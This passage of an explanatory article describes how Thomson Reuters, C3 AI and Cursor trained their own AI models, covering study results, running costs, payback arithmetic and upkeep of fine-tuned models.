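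In a blind study with more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred Thomson to five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Thomson could search Thomson Reuters's legal databases and Reuters news, while the others could search only the web. The result is good evidence for the product as a whole, but only weak evidence that the training improved it.

Thomson Reuters's largest reported gain came from changes to the software around the model, not from prompts or training. In *Thomson 1*, Bronsdon (2026) interviewed Hron about CoCounsel, the company's AI assistant for lawyers. CoCounsel's success rate on an internal set of legal tasks rose from about 25% to over 70%, which Hron attributes to rebuilding the assistant's tools and the software that directs it. The company worked on training Thomson afterwards.

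### Five to ten per cent of the work

Thomson supplements the commercial models in CoCounsel. According to Lorica, it handles 5% to 10% of the product's AI processing, mainly reviewing large sets of documents such as the contracts in a company takeover. Hron said at the launch that CoCounsel still relied mostly on Claude, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

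Bulk review is a sensible place to start because it keeps processors busy. They can work all night on a queue of 50,000 contracts, whereas lawyers' questions arrive mostly in office hours. Hasker expects a significant cost advantage over leading commercial models if the company can use its rented processors at close to full capacity. If a processor costs $5.12 an hour and can generate 1,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $1.42 when it runs constantly and $7.11 when it runs only a fifth of the time.

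Thomson Reuters would still need a very large workload to recover $40 million through lower running costs. Suppose it wants its money back in five years, or $8 million a year, and Thomson costs half as much to run as the models it replaces. If Thomson handles 10% of CoCounsel's work, the company saves 5% of what it would otherwise spend on commercial models for CoCounsel, so that spending would have to be $160 million a year. If Thomson handles half of the work, $32 million a year would be enough. Much of the return therefore depends on moving more of the company's products onto Thomson. Thomson Reuters is also discussing licences with large law firms.

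Hron compares using other companies' models to renting a house, which builds no equity. The company's training data, tests and software fit this idea of equity better than the weights do, because the weights lose value whenever a better open model appears. LawNext reports that the company changed its starting model close to half a dozen times during the project. This version took three months from the first experiments with Qwen3.5. If 30 people each cost $300,000 a year, three months of their work costs $2.25 million, five times the cost of computing for the final run. Chen and colleagues expect later rounds to go faster now that the process exists.

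Hasker also warns other firms about upkeep. He says large accounting firms have often built tax software on his company's content, then come back a year or more later and offered to sell it because maintaining it was harder than building it. He has an interest in the point, since he was arguing that law firms should use his model instead of making their own. But Thomson's constant need to replace its own starting model supports it.

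### C3 AI and Cursor

C3 AI, which sells software for building business applications, had a stronger reason to fine-tune a model. Its programmers use an in-house system for describing data that doesn't appear in public training text. Lorica reports that models that could only look up the documentation passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Leading commercial models that could use tools and work in several steps passed around 60%, but took about two minutes per response. C3 AI now uses its own fine-tuned model, Narwhal, for this specialised coding and for customer support, and lets customers use other models elsewhere on its platform.

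Two minutes may be acceptable for a long programming task but not for a suggestion that a programmer is waiting for. Training can shorten the wait because the model no longer has to work through the documentation by reading and testing for every request. C3 AI did this training with a small data-science group, though it has had to repeat it across five generations of models as better open ones came out.

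Cursor built far more of its own training infrastructure, including software for large-scale reinforcement learning. It chose Kimi K2.5 as the starting point for one version of its Composer model after testing candidates on coding knowledge and on Cursor's own code. It then trained the model in coding environments with tools like those in the finished product. Programmers send Cursor enough requests to justify the cost of training, and running the code is a cheap way to score much of the model's work. Cursor still offers other companies' models alongside Composer.
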